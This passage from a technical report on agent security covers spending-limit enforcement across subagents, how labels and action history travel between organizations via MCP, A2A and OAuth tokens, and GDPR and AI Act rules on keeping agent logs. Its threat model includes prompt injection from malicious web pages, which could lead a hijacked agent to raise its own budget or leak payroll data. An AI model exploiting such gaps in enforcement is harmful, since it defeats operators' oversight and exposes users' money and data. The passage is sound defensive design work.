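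If all *N* limiters lose contact with one another, each may allow the full limit, for a total of up to *N* times the intended amount. Raghavan and colleagues propose that each limiter reduce the limit by 1/*N* for every other limiter it can't reach. If ten limiters split into groups of six and four, the groups enforce 60 and 40 percent of the limit, which add up to 100 percent. They did not study attacks in which a limiter sends false figures.

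This fallback doesn't work for a daily spending total, because the points would have to divide the money that is left, and their copies of that amount may differ. Suppose $1,000 is left when 50 points lose contact, but half of them have old copies that show $5,000. Those 25 points would each take $100 and the other 25 would each take $20, for a total of $3,000.

### Dividing a reservation among subagents

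A parent agent can divide its budget among subagents in the same way that a site passes on its rights. Suppose Ana's agent has $3,000 for a business trip and starts one subagent to book flights and another to book hotels. If both subagents merely inherited the $3,000 limit, they and the parent could together spend $9,000. The enforcement point should instead move the money:

1. It reserves $3,000 from the deployment's budget for the parent's task.
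2. It moves $1,200 to the flight subagent and $1,000 to the hotel subagent, which leaves the parent $800.
3. It checks each subagent's payments against that subagent's own balance. A subagent that starts further subagents has to divide what it holds.
4. When a subagent finishes, the enforcement point returns the unused money to the parent, except for any sum whose payment is still in progress.
5. When the parent finishes, the enforcement point returns the rest to the deployment's budget.

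The enforcement point has to do this arithmetic, because a model that has read a malicious web page might give itself a larger budget. When a subagent requests more money from its parent, the enforcement point can also use Balegas and colleagues' safeguard against repeated requests.

O'Neil describes a master transaction that starts subordinate transactions on other computers. Each subordinate saves its reservation and reports back, and the master then sends them all the same instruction, either to commit or to abort. This suits the business trip, where a flight is useless without a hotel, if the airline and the hotel will hold a booking until that instruction arrives. But in a batch of unrelated invoices, one failed payment would needlessly cancel the others.

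A one-use approval allows only one action, so the enforcement point can give Ana's approval of a single email to only one of her agent's two subagents. Similarly, if the company allows only five more unlabeled answers about a payroll file, the parent agent can give two to one subagent and three to another.

Some payments fall under two limits, for instance $2,000 for Ana and $10,000 for the deployment. The enforcement point can reserve the amount under Ana's limit first, then under the deployment's, and release the first reservation if the second fails. Balegas and colleagues suggest the same procedure for linked counters, but say it needs further protection against a crash between the two steps. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), an overview of data structures that several computers can update independently, describes escrow for conditions that involve several such structures.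 It leaves open which other kinds of rules could work this way.

### Which limits can be approximate

Approximate counts work best for limits on request rates. If 50 agents together send a database 53 requests in a second when the limit is 50, the database may respond a little more slowly, and the limiters can correct the rate soon afterwards. A budget for model calls can also rely on an approximate count if the company can afford to exceed the budget slightly or sets the limit a little below its true maximum.

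Irreversible payments need an exact limit, because correcting the count later won't recover the money. The same applies to one-use approvals, deletions without a backup and caps on how many customer records an agent may read. For all of these, the company should use a central counter, fixed shares or escrow, and block the action when an enforcement point can't confirm that it would stay within the limit.

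A company should judge an approximate limit by its worst-case overspend if the limit is meant to stop attackers. Ordinary agents will rarely all spend at the same moment, so the usual overspend may be small. But an attacker who controls several instances can start their payments together, just after an update, and spend as much as the old copies allow.

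## Carrying history across organizations

A company can connect all its own enforcement points to one record, but it can't do the same for a tool or agent that another company runs. Suppose Ana's employer, company A, uses an agent at company B to deliver files. B's agent receives a file and an address, but no record of the payroll data and web page that A's agent read, Ana's approvals or the money already spent that day. A history-dependent rule at B therefore starts from an empty history, as in a new session.

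History also gets lost when B's agent replies to A's. B's agent may have read a malicious web page before replying, but A's agent receives only the reply.

### Where AgentCore's sessions stop

According to AWS, the signed token that carries an AgentCore session ID between components also lists the AgentCore services the request has passed through. The token doesn't contain past events, which stay in AgentCore's own record.

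Sessions work only within one AWS account and Region. Two companies normally have separate accounts, and AWS warns that temporal policies don't control requests between a gateway and an agent in different accounts. So the history doesn't carry over from one company to the other, even if both use AgentCore.

A request may pass through B's gateway and return to A's account in the same session if B writes code to forward the token. But B couldn't use the token for its own rules, because only AWS's services can read it.

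### Identifiers in MCP

Agents often connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. In the previous version, a tool server could issue a session ID, which the client then had to send with every later call. Vaswani (2026) notes in *Migrate Sessions to Stateless Requests with MCP 2026-07-28* that issuing one was optional.

The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated July 28, 2026, has no sessions. A server that needs to connect several calls now issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary argument (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For example, a shop's server might create a basket and return a `basket_id`, which the model includes whenever it adds an item. The project's announcement of the new version recommends handles partly because the model can see them and pass them from one step to the next. That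 visibility is a drawback for a permission rule, because if the shop capped spending per basket, the agent could create a second basket. To enforce a cap, a server should count by authenticated caller instead.

Each MCP request also includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and should include the name of the client software. None of these fields holds a label or an earlier action. Servers can attach hints to a tool, such as whether it is read-only, but these describe the tool, not the data a particular call returns. In March 2026, the MCP project listed five open proposals for further annotations, including a draft from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. According to a summary posted in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, a related proposal, the draft's labels would cover both requests and results and persist across an agent's sessions. The July changelog doesn't include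 these labels.

MCP lets B ask for a missing approval. B's server can respond to a call with a question, such as whether to delete three files, and A's software then repeats the call with Ana's answer. B doesn't need to know about earlier approvals if it can ask for a new one. But the answer arrives through A's software, so B has to trust that the software asked Ana.

### Identifiers in A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a standard for agents that give each other work. Google introduced it in 2025, and the Linux Foundation now governs it. It is designed for agents that cooperate without access to each other's internals, so the agent receiving a request can't see what the requesting agent did beforehand.

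An A2A task has an ID, a context ID, a state, a history and artifacts (its results), according to the Agentic AI Foundation. The history consists of messages the two agents have exchanged, so it includes the payroll read only if A's agent mentioned it. The history an agent receives may also be incomplete, since LangChain's A2A server returns at most ten messages per request.

A2A's context ID groups related tasks. In an early version of the specification, the ID was optional and the receiving agent generated it. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* explains that each broker, an agent that passes work to others, generates its own context and task IDs for the requests it receives. If organization A's agent sends a request to B's, and B's agent then sends one to C's, no single ID covers the whole chain.

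| Identifier | Who issues it | What it groups | Labels or earlier actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP session ID (removed in July 2026) | The tool server | One client's calls to one server | None |
| MCP handle | The tool server | Calls about one object, such as a basket | None |
| A2A context ID | Usually the receiving agent | Related tasks between two agents | Messages between those agents |
| A2A task ID | The receiving agent | One task | The task's state, messages and results |
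| AgentCore policy session ID | The calling application | Calls within one AWS account and Region | Leads to AgentCore's event record |

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABreak*, looked for weaknesses in version 1.0 of the A2A specification that would remain even if everyone followed it fully. They used a language model to help turn the text into a formal model with 37 states and 76 transitions, and reported 11 vulnerabilities. Two of these directly affect how rules can count past actions. The specification doesn't tie a context to the client that started it, so a rule that counted events by context might mix two customers' histories. It also doesn't pass the original user's identity along a chain of agents. An agent two steps from Ana can't verify that a request came from her, so it can't count the request toward her limit.

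These findings are about the specification, and individual products may be stricter. For example, LangChain's server rejects task IDs that another agent issued. Lotfi and colleagues have reported both problems to A2A's maintainers and are working with them on fixes.

### Tokens and headers that could carry history

Two extensions of OAuth, the standard that supports delegation tokens, could carry part of an agent's history. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a short-lived signed token that accompanies a request inside one trust domain, such as a company's network. One service in the domain issues all the tokens and sets their contents. A token identifies the user and the purpose of the request, and can include details such as an order to buy 100 shares. It normally stays unchanged as the request moves from program to program, so it wouldn't show that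 an agent read payroll data after the token was issued. But the service may issue a replacement with added facts, as long as the replacement doesn't permit more than the original.

No other domain may accept the token. For requests that cross a boundary, Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend the method that Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026) describe in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*. Company A could combine the two as follows:

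1. A's enforcement point records that the agent has read payroll data.
2. A's token service issues a replacement transaction token that includes this fact.
3. A's authorization server, the service that grants access to A's systems, exchanges the token for a signed grant addressed to B's authorization server.
4. B's authorization server checks the signature with A's public key and issues an access token for B's agent.
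5. B's enforcement point reads the payroll fact from the access token and applies its rule.

Neither draft defines a field for the payroll fact, which could be lost at several of these steps. Either authorization server may remove details, partly to protect privacy. Schwenkschuster and colleagues give the example of a bank that sends a payment company a customer's $10,000 transaction limit but leaves out the account type. They stress that both sides must agree on what such details mean, but they don't define a format for them. Under the transaction token draft, recipients must ignore any field they don't understand. That is sensible for optional information, but it is dangerous when the field carries a restriction, because a program that doesn't recognize "payroll" would proceed as if the field were absent.

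If A sent Ana's full daily limit to several payment companies, each could allow her to spend that full amount, as happens when enforcement points aren't connected. A could instead use escrow, reserving $2,000 of the limit for one request and sending only that figure.

These tokens may soon identify agents too. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposed separate fields for the acting agent and for whoever started it. The next version of the draft uses existing fields instead. Both versions identify who is acting, which would help B count by user, but neither records what the agent has already done.

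Trace Context and Baggage, two formats from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), travel with a request so that engineers can follow it through many systems. A Trace Context header contains an ID for the whole request and an ID for the latest step. MCP's current version specifies where to put it. If A and B both log the trace ID, they can match their records after an incident, but B can't use the ID beforehand to look up A's payroll read. Baggage holds named values, so A could add `data=payroll`. However, neither format includes a signature, and any program along the way can read, change or delete the value. B may also pass it on to other companies unintentionally.

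| Mechanism | Status | Signature | What a dishonest sender can omit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tokens | IETF draft; in August 2026 it had working-group consensus but still awaited submission for approval | The domain's token service signs the whole token | Events that nobody reports to the token service |
| Identity chaining | IETF draft; in August 2026 it was in the queue for publication as a proposed standard | A's authorization server signs the grant | Everything about the past, though B must be able to identify the user or other subject |
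| Trace Context | W3C standard since 2020 | None | The whole header |
| Baggage | Still a W3C draft in 2024 | None | Any value, or the whole header |

The two drafts from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most internet standards, give B good evidence of who sent a request, but no evidence that the sender reported everything relevant.

### Whose labels can the receiver believe?

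A message from a verified sender can still contain malicious instructions, so *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes labeling the content itself with the verified source. The receiving agent would keep the label when it stored the message or derived something from it. The label would help the agent remember who sent the message, but it wouldn't show where the sender got the content.

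Researchers studied whose labels to believe long before companies used language model agents. DStar, which three of HiStar's designers published in 2008, uses labels across machines that don't fully trust each other. The name of each category of secret includes its creator's public key, so any machine can verify who has authority over the category. A machine sends labeled data to another only if someone with that authority has certified the recipient for that category. Fabric, a 2009 system for sharing data and code between organizations, follows a similar principle, that a machine can harm only the people who have chosen to trust it.

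B should therefore judge A's labels by who would suffer if they were false. If A leaves the payroll label off its own salary file, any resulting leak mostly harms A and its employees. B can therefore usually rely on A to protect its own secrets, though a hijacked agent at A might not. If the file contains a third company's secrets, A shouldn't be able to remove the label without that company's permission. If A wrongly labels a file "vetted, contains no planted instructions", B suffers, so B should accept that label only if it has its own reasons to trust A's vetting.

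B can be much more willing to accept restrictions, since an unnecessary one can't cause a leak. But if A marked every file secret and B's agent handled several customers' files in one context, the agent might soon be unable to send anything. B can limit this problem by giving each customer's work a separate context.

*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) gives agents only opaque handles. The enforcement layer keeps the record behind each handle, works out the label from that record, and blocks the action if it can't find one of the sources. Labels don't travel with the data, because a compromised program in the middle could then choose which label arrives. This is a good design when one operator runs the layer, but it is harder to extend to A and B. The layer protects its records with a secret key, and anyone who can check a record with that key can also forge one, so the two companies would need public-key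 signatures or a third party that both trust.

### One payroll file with four amounts of history

After reading the untrusted note and the payroll data, Ana's agent asks B's agent to send a payroll file to an outside accountant, whom Ana has approved. A allows B to handle payroll files, so A's enforcement point doesn't treat the transfer to B as external email. Suppose B counts only what A sends and applies R1, which forbids external email once untrusted content and payroll data are both in the history, and R3, which requires prior approval.

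| What A sends with the request | R1 at B | R3 at B | What B learns about A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Blocked | Allowed | Web pages, suppliers, payments and the times of each |
| Signed summary: "payroll data, untrusted content, recipient approved" | Blocked | Allowed | These three facts |
| One label: "payroll" | Allowed | Blocked | The file came from payroll |
| Nothing | Allowed | Blocked | Only what the request and file reveal |

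Losing history makes R1's verdicts laxer and R3's stricter, as the proof about lost events implies. If B enforced both rules, it would block the email in every row, but in the last two rows only because the approval is missing. If B then asked for the approval and Ana gave it, the file would go out even though R1 should have stopped it.

The full history and the summary lead to the same verdicts, but the summary reveals much less. The full history would be better if B had a rule that A hadn't anticipated, such as one that blocks files based on payroll data more than a week old. It might also help B notice a mistake in A's classification, if B understood A's event names. But a long list can omit a crucial event as easily as a summary can, and A's signature wouldn't reveal the omission in either case.

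A single label is enough for simpler rules. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), which examines the security of MCP tools, an item *x* may go to a destination *d* only if

ℓ(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*),

where ℓ(*x*) is the set of labels on the item and *c*(*d*) is the set of labels that the destination may receive. If the accountant's set includes "payroll" and a supplier's doesn't, B can send the file to the accountant and refuse to send it to the supplier. B needs no history for this, but it does need A's list of who may receive payroll files.

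### The case for sending history and the case for withholding it

The main reason to send history is that B may need to apply its own rule. A's enforcement point can't control what B's agent does after accepting the request. B may also know something A doesn't, such as that the accountant's address recently started forwarding mail to someone else. B can respond appropriately only if it knows the file is sensitive.

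The case for withholding history starts with secrecy. A label such as "merger with company C" gives away the secret it is meant to protect. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* treats labels and the names of items as public, so a company using that design would have to choose names that reveal nothing. Even a neutral label such as "restricted-7" lets B see which files belong together. A full history reveals far more, and may include personal data. (The next section covers lawful transfer.)

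Another obstacle is that companies may define the same label differently. At one company, "confidential" may mean that any employee can read a file, while at another only named people can. The organization sending the history can also leave out that the agent read payroll data, or invent an approval.

A can often avoid the problem by applying its rules before it sends the request. The request already names the accountant, so A's enforcement point, which has the whole history, can apply R1 as though Ana's agent were emailing the accountant directly. It would block this request. If a request passed, A could send B a signed permission to deliver one particular file to one address, once, within ten minutes. B would then need no history from A.

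This approach reveals little and should be the default for requests that specify the action completely. It doesn't work when A leaves decisions to B's agent. If the request is "send this to whoever handles our audit", A can't check the recipient because B's agent hasn't chosen one yet. In that case, A should send a label or a short signed summary, or require B to ask again once its agent has found the recipient.

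### Treating unlabeled input as untrusted

One reply to all these difficulties is that B can assume the worst about any unlabeled input, so it doesn't need honest labels from everyone. The MCP project already recommends something similar for tools. Clients should assume that a tool without annotations can change or destroy things and that it deals with the outside world. The project admits that clients vary in how strictly they follow these defaults. Its advice to treat outside content as potentially untrusted also suits B's replies to A.

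But R1 still allows the email if B treats A's unlabeled payroll file as untrusted but not secret. To prevent this, B would have to treat every unlabeled file as secret too, and could then send none of them to outsiders without asking. Suppose B delivers 2,000 unlabeled files a day, and 20 of them contain salaries. B would have to ask its customers about all 2,000 to catch those 20. At 30 seconds each, this would take almost 17 hours of people's time every day, and many customers would soon approve requests without reading them.

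There would be fewer delays as more companies labeled their files, and the delays would give them a reason to do so. But they would also give careless companies a reason to label everything "public". *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes making labels for confidentiality and trust compulsory in MCP. It suggests that companies could trust the labels on their own tools, but may have to rely on approved vendors or have someone certify the labels first when using outside tools. B could similarly accept labels from customers it has contracts with and ask about files from everyone else.

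### Testing a shared label format

None of this research shows whether independent companies could use each other's labels in practice. To find out, several operators with different agent software would have to agree on a small set of labels, such as "untrusted source", "secret, ask the owner" and "approved for this recipient", and exchange real requests. Some requests should pass through a third operator, and in some trials one operator should drop labels or invent approvals.

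Afterwards, investigators with access to every operator's logs could work out the verdict each rule would have given with the full history. They could then count how often the receiver reached the same verdict, how many legitimate requests it blocked, and how often people had to step in. They should repeat the requests with signed summaries, with single labels and with no labels, and have someone try to infer each sender's secrets from the labels alone.

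Testing could start with MCP, because a proposal for its standard now can't become final until the project's shared test suite includes a matching scenario. Such a scenario could check that software passes a label on unchanged and refuses an action when it doesn't recognize a restriction. But only a trial between separate companies could show whether "secret" means the same thing to the sender and the receiver.

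## Data protection law and the retention of action histories

An agent's history usually contains information about people. Ana's log records when she worked, which suppliers she paid and what she asked her agent to do. The payroll results in it include her colleagues' salaries, and the web page from session 1 may name people who have never dealt with her employer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, any information relating to an identifiable person is personal data. If Ana's employer is in the EU, it therefore needs a legal reason to keep the log and has to delete it when that reason no longer applies.

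According to *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), published by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, agent logs can protect people by letting auditors trace what an agent did and by deterring abuse. They can also lead to "hyper-surveillance" of users, leak in a breach, or be used to adjust a model. If a company uses one language model for several purposes, the model's log contains prompts from all of them, including details about people who have nothing to do with any of the tasks. Pliauškaitė writes in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the AEPD was the first European authority to publish such detailed guidance on agents, a month after the UK's regulator published a shorter commentary.

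A wider history window worsens the conflict between security and privacy. With a session window, the company can delete the enforcement record when the session ends. With a user window, it needs a stable identifier for Ana and must keep the record for as long as the longest limit lasts. One session might show that she paid a supplier, but a month of sessions shows her working hours, her absences and her mistakes. The causal window leaves out her unrelated work, but it can link her records to a colleague's if a note passes between their sessions.

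### What the GDPR requires

| Article | Duty | Effect on an action history |
|---|---|---|
| 5, purpose limitation | Collect data for stated purposes and don't use it in incompatible ways | The company can't assume it may use R2's records to judge Ana's performance |
| 5, data minimization | Limit data to what the purpose needs | R2 needs amounts and times, but not the text of invoices |
| 5, storage limitation | Don't keep data about identifiable people longer than the purpose needs | Each rule needs its own deletion date |
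| 6, lawful basis | Have one of six legal grounds, such as consent, a legal obligation or a legitimate interest | Security usually relies on legitimate interest |
| 17, erasure | Delete a person's data on request in certain cases | The company must be able to find that person's data in logs and memory |
| 22, automated decisions | Don't subject people to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, except under certain conditions | Some automatic blocks need human review |
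| 25, protection by design and by default | Build these principles into the system and process only necessary data by default | The company chooses fields and deletion dates before it deploys the agent |

The AEPD accepts legitimate interest as a basis for the extra cybersecurity processing that comes with using an agent, provided the processing is necessary, proportionate and aimed at security. A daily total for R2 should meet those conditions easily. A permanent copy of every prompt, kept in case a future detector can use it, would be much harder to defend. Processing health data and other special categories of data needs a further justification, so a hospital that logs an agent's opening of a chart has good reason not to copy the chart into the log.

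The right to erasure under Article 17 arises only in certain cases, chiefly when the company no longer needs the data, when someone withdraws the consent it relied on, or when someone objects and the company has no overriding reason to continue processing the data. The article's exceptions include legal obligations under EU or national law and the defense of legal claims, but there is no general exception for security. Suppose Ana asks her employer on Monday evening to erase the record of her $4,000 transfer. If it complied at once, R2 would let her send another $10,000 on Tuesday morning. The company has good grounds to refuse, because it still needs the figure to apply R2. It also normally has up to a month to respond, and by then the figure will have expired. The company would find it much harder to refuse a request to erase a two-year-old prompt.

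To judge whether Article 22 applies, the AEPD looks at whether a decision significantly affects someone's circumstances or choices, has a prolonged effect, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. A blocked email will rarely meet that standard, but an automatic ban from a platform where someone earns a living might. A longer window makes such effects more likely, because old events can keep a restriction in place for months. Where the article allows a fully automated decision based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human review and contest the result.

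### Guidance that favors both short and long histories

Several of the AEPD's recommendations limit what a history can contain. A company should consider separating an agent's memory by purpose, case and user, so that, for example, a password supplied for one purpose isn't available for another. A shared component such as the language model should log each request's origin and type, but not its content. Other components and outside services should receive one-time tokens in place of the user's identity, which makes profiling harder.

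Other recommendations in the same guidance depend on a longer history. The AEPD advises companies to record the sources and services an agent used and to monitor query patterns over the long term. It also presents a version of Meta's Rule of Two as a minimum safeguard. An enforcement point can apply that rule only if it has a record of what the agent has read.

A company can follow much of both sets of advice if the enforcement point alone keeps the link between Ana and her one-time tokens. R2 can then add up her transfers across sessions, while the operators of individual tools can't easily connect her visits. But the enforcement point can then link all her activity to her, so few people should have access to it.

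Replacing names with codes doesn't necessarily take data outside the GDPR. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered comments that an EU agency had sent to a consulting firm under codes instead of names. The case concerned a parallel law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR. The Court held that the comments were personal data for the agency, which could match the codes to names. Whether they were also personal data for the firm depended on whether it could realistically identify the people who wrote them. A hash of Ana's email address is therefore personal data for her employer. It may not be for a tool operator that receives only the hash, unless the operator has a list of addresses to hash and compare.

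### Logging duties under the AI Act

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help people identify risks and monitor how the systems work. The article specifies what to log only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the input data that led to a match. For other systems, it arguably allows a log that records the type, time and outcome of each event without the text of prompts.

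Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless there is a different rule in other law, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data". The European Commission's *Article 26* places a similar duty on deployers, the organizations that use the systems, and *Obligations on deployers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives the same six-month minimum.

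The exception can be read in two ways. On one reading, the six-month rule is itself a legal obligation, which gives companies a lawful basis for keeping the logs and an exception to erasure. On the other, the GDPR's storage limitation can require earlier deletion when a log contains more personal data than its purpose needs. A company can avoid much of this dispute by leaving unnecessary content out of the log. After six months, it needs its own reason to keep the log. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has worked with the Commission on guidelines about how the two laws interact, which its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) schedules for 2026.

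The logging duties don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) sets these dates:

| System | Logging duties start |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as hiring (Annex III) | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk because it is part of a regulated product (Annex I) | August 2, 2028 |
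| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Intended for use by public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest, even if it is older and unchanged |

Many ordinary agents will stay outside these duties. Being an agent doesn't make a system high-risk, although the Omnibus includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. Paying invoices isn't one of the listed uses. Under the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), people who use an agent for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, and open-source systems are outside the Act unless someone puts them on the market as high-risk systems. A provider may conclude that its system isn't high-risk despite working in a listed area, though Freshfields notes that the provider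 must still register it. The GDPR applies to companies in all these cases.

White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that separate proposals to amend the GDPR are still under negotiation. Freshfields expects an agreement in the first half of 2027.

### When an authority orders a company to keep its logs

In May 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI over copyright, and the logs were potential evidence. The duty to preserve new logs ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

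For European users, a US order to retain data conflicts with the right to erasure in Article 17 of the GDPR. The article's exception for legal obligations covers only EU law and the laws of member states, so a US order doesn't qualify by itself. The exception for legal claims might apply, depending on how it is interpreted.

The Omnibus creates a similar power within the EU. The Council of the EU's text lets the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, order certain companies to keep any data it considers necessary to check their compliance with the AI Act. This power mainly covers companies that develop both a model and the system built on it, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Ana's employer wouldn't be covered if it bought its agent from someone else, but the agent's provider might be.

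Neither kind of order requires a company to recover text it never recorded, so minimizing a log also limits what a later order can preserve.

### Replacing Ana's log with a few values

Suppose Ana's employer stops keeping a full log and stores only a 24-hour total, an expiry time and two labels. On Tuesday morning, after her agent has queried payroll, the record contains:

- Ana: $4,000 transferred, expires Tuesday at 15:00
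- Session 2: "untrusted content" and "payroll data"

The suppliers' names, the web page's address, the salaries and Ana's prompts are gone. R2 still blocks the $7,000 transfer at 10:00, because it would bring the total to $11,000. R1 still blocks the external email in session 2 and allows one from session 3. The labels must last as long as the session's context, and the stored note needs its own "untrusted" label.

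A single expiry time works badly once there are several transfers. If Ana sends $5,000 at 10:00 instead of $7,000, the total becomes $9,000. If that total still expires at 15:00, she can send another $10,000 a minute later, which makes $15,000 in about five hours. If each transfer instead resets the expiry time to 24 hours after it, Monday's $4,000 counts for 19 hours too long. And if she never goes 24 hours without a transfer, nothing ever expires, so R2 would block her 21st transfer of $500 even if she made only one or two a day. The 25 hourly totals described earlier are a better choice. They show roughly when she made payments, but not whom she paid.

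| Rule or task | With the reduced record |
|---|---|
| R1: no external email after untrusted content and payroll data | Works |
| R2: at most $10,000 in 24 hours | Works with hourly totals |
| R3: an external email needs a prior approval | Blocks every email, because the record has no approvals |
| At most $50,000 in 30 days | Doesn't work without daily totals |
| Preventing a duplicate payment after a crash | Doesn't work without an entry for the payment in progress |
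| A new rule introduced next week | Can use only these totals and labels |

The company can fix R3 by storing each approval with its recipient and an expiry time, and deleting it after use. It can keep an entry for a payment in progress until the bank confirms the result. Both additions are small and serve a specific rule, so they are easy to justify under Article 5.

An auditor loses much more. The bank's statement can confirm that Ana sent $4,000, but nothing shows which page caused the "untrusted" label or whether that page contained an attack. The auditor also can't check whether R2 gave the right verdict last month, because the enforcement point has since overwritten the total R2 used. If someone changed the record to let a payment through, the change may have left no trace.

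Ana can also be worse off if she disputes a blocked email, because her employer can tell her that both labels were present but not why they were there. The AEPD advises that people who review automated decisions should have the information they need, and this record may not contain it.

A company could therefore keep two stores. The enforcement point would use only the reduced record. A few investigators would have access to a fuller, pseudonymised log, which the company would delete after a set period, such as 30 days. Attacks discovered after that would still escape investigation. A high-risk system would probably need an event log for at least six months, because a total that the system keeps overwriting is unlikely to count as a recording of events.

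### Erasing content whose taint still matters

Suppose the web page from session 1 was about Ben, a sales manager at a supplier. Ben asks Ana's employer to erase his data, and the company no longer needs it. The page may also have contained planted instructions that influenced several of the agent's notes, including some that don't mention Ben. If the company deletes the page and every record of it, those notes may look clean, as notes without listed parents do in MemLineage, and R1 would then allow emails it should block.

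Removing the page from the agent's search results isn't enough to satisfy Ben's request. Ding and colleagues describe forgetting in agent memory as "a retrieval edit, not an erasure", and warn that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it.

The company can delete the page and everything derived from it. This gives Ben the most protection, because a summary may contain his details even if it doesn't name him. It is also safe for R1 if the deletion is complete, since deleted text can't influence the agent. But the company has to find every derived note, including copies in backups and at outside services, and that requires a record of links that privacy is a reason not to keep. It would also lose useful notes that contain nothing about Ben. An attacker could file an erasure request to destroy evidence, though the exception for legal claims may let the company keep what it needs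 for a case.

The company can instead erase Ben's details wherever they appear and keep only an "untrusted" label on the notes that remain. R1 then works as before. The label reveals nothing about Ben as long as it doesn't include his name or the page's address. But nobody can later examine the page and decide it was harmless, so the label may restrict the agent for as long as the notes exist. The label on the agent's notes may also still be personal data about Ana, and the company has to justify keeping it.

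The third option is a tombstone, an entry in an append-only log showing that an item existed and that someone deleted it. Ouyang and Hou use tombstones in MemLineage, whose log stores a hash of each memory entry. A tombstone can preserve the item's label and its links to later notes, and an auditor can tell an authorized deletion from tampering. The privacy objection is that the log's entries are permanent. If the company also keeps a list of erasure requests, which it may want as proof that it handled them, the time of a deletion may link the tombstone to Ben.

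The hash can also reveal what the company erased. If the item was a salary, someone could hash every whole-dollar amount up to $200,000 in about a second and look for a match. MemLineage adds a random 16-byte value to each entry, which prevents this guessing if the hash covers the random value and the company deletes that value with the content. But each entry also includes a plain hash of its original source, which the tombstone should leave out.

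Article 17 applies to Ben's details in derived notes as well as on the page, and it doesn't exempt append-only logs or systems that make deletion difficult. It doesn't require the company to delete notes that contain nothing about him. Whether a bare label or a hash still relates to Ben is open to interpretation. After *EDPS v SRB*, that depends largely on whether the holder could realistically connect it to him. How long R1 justifies keeping a tombstone that does relate to him is also a matter of judgment.

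Keeping the label without the content is the best default, because R1 needs only the label. A tombstone is worth the privacy risk when an outside auditor must be able to detect secret deletions. The company could start a new log every six months and delete each old one once no remaining note depends on it, which would eventually remove the tombstones too. If the page turns out to contain an attack, the company should delete everything derived from the page after investigators have saved the evidence they are allowed to keep.
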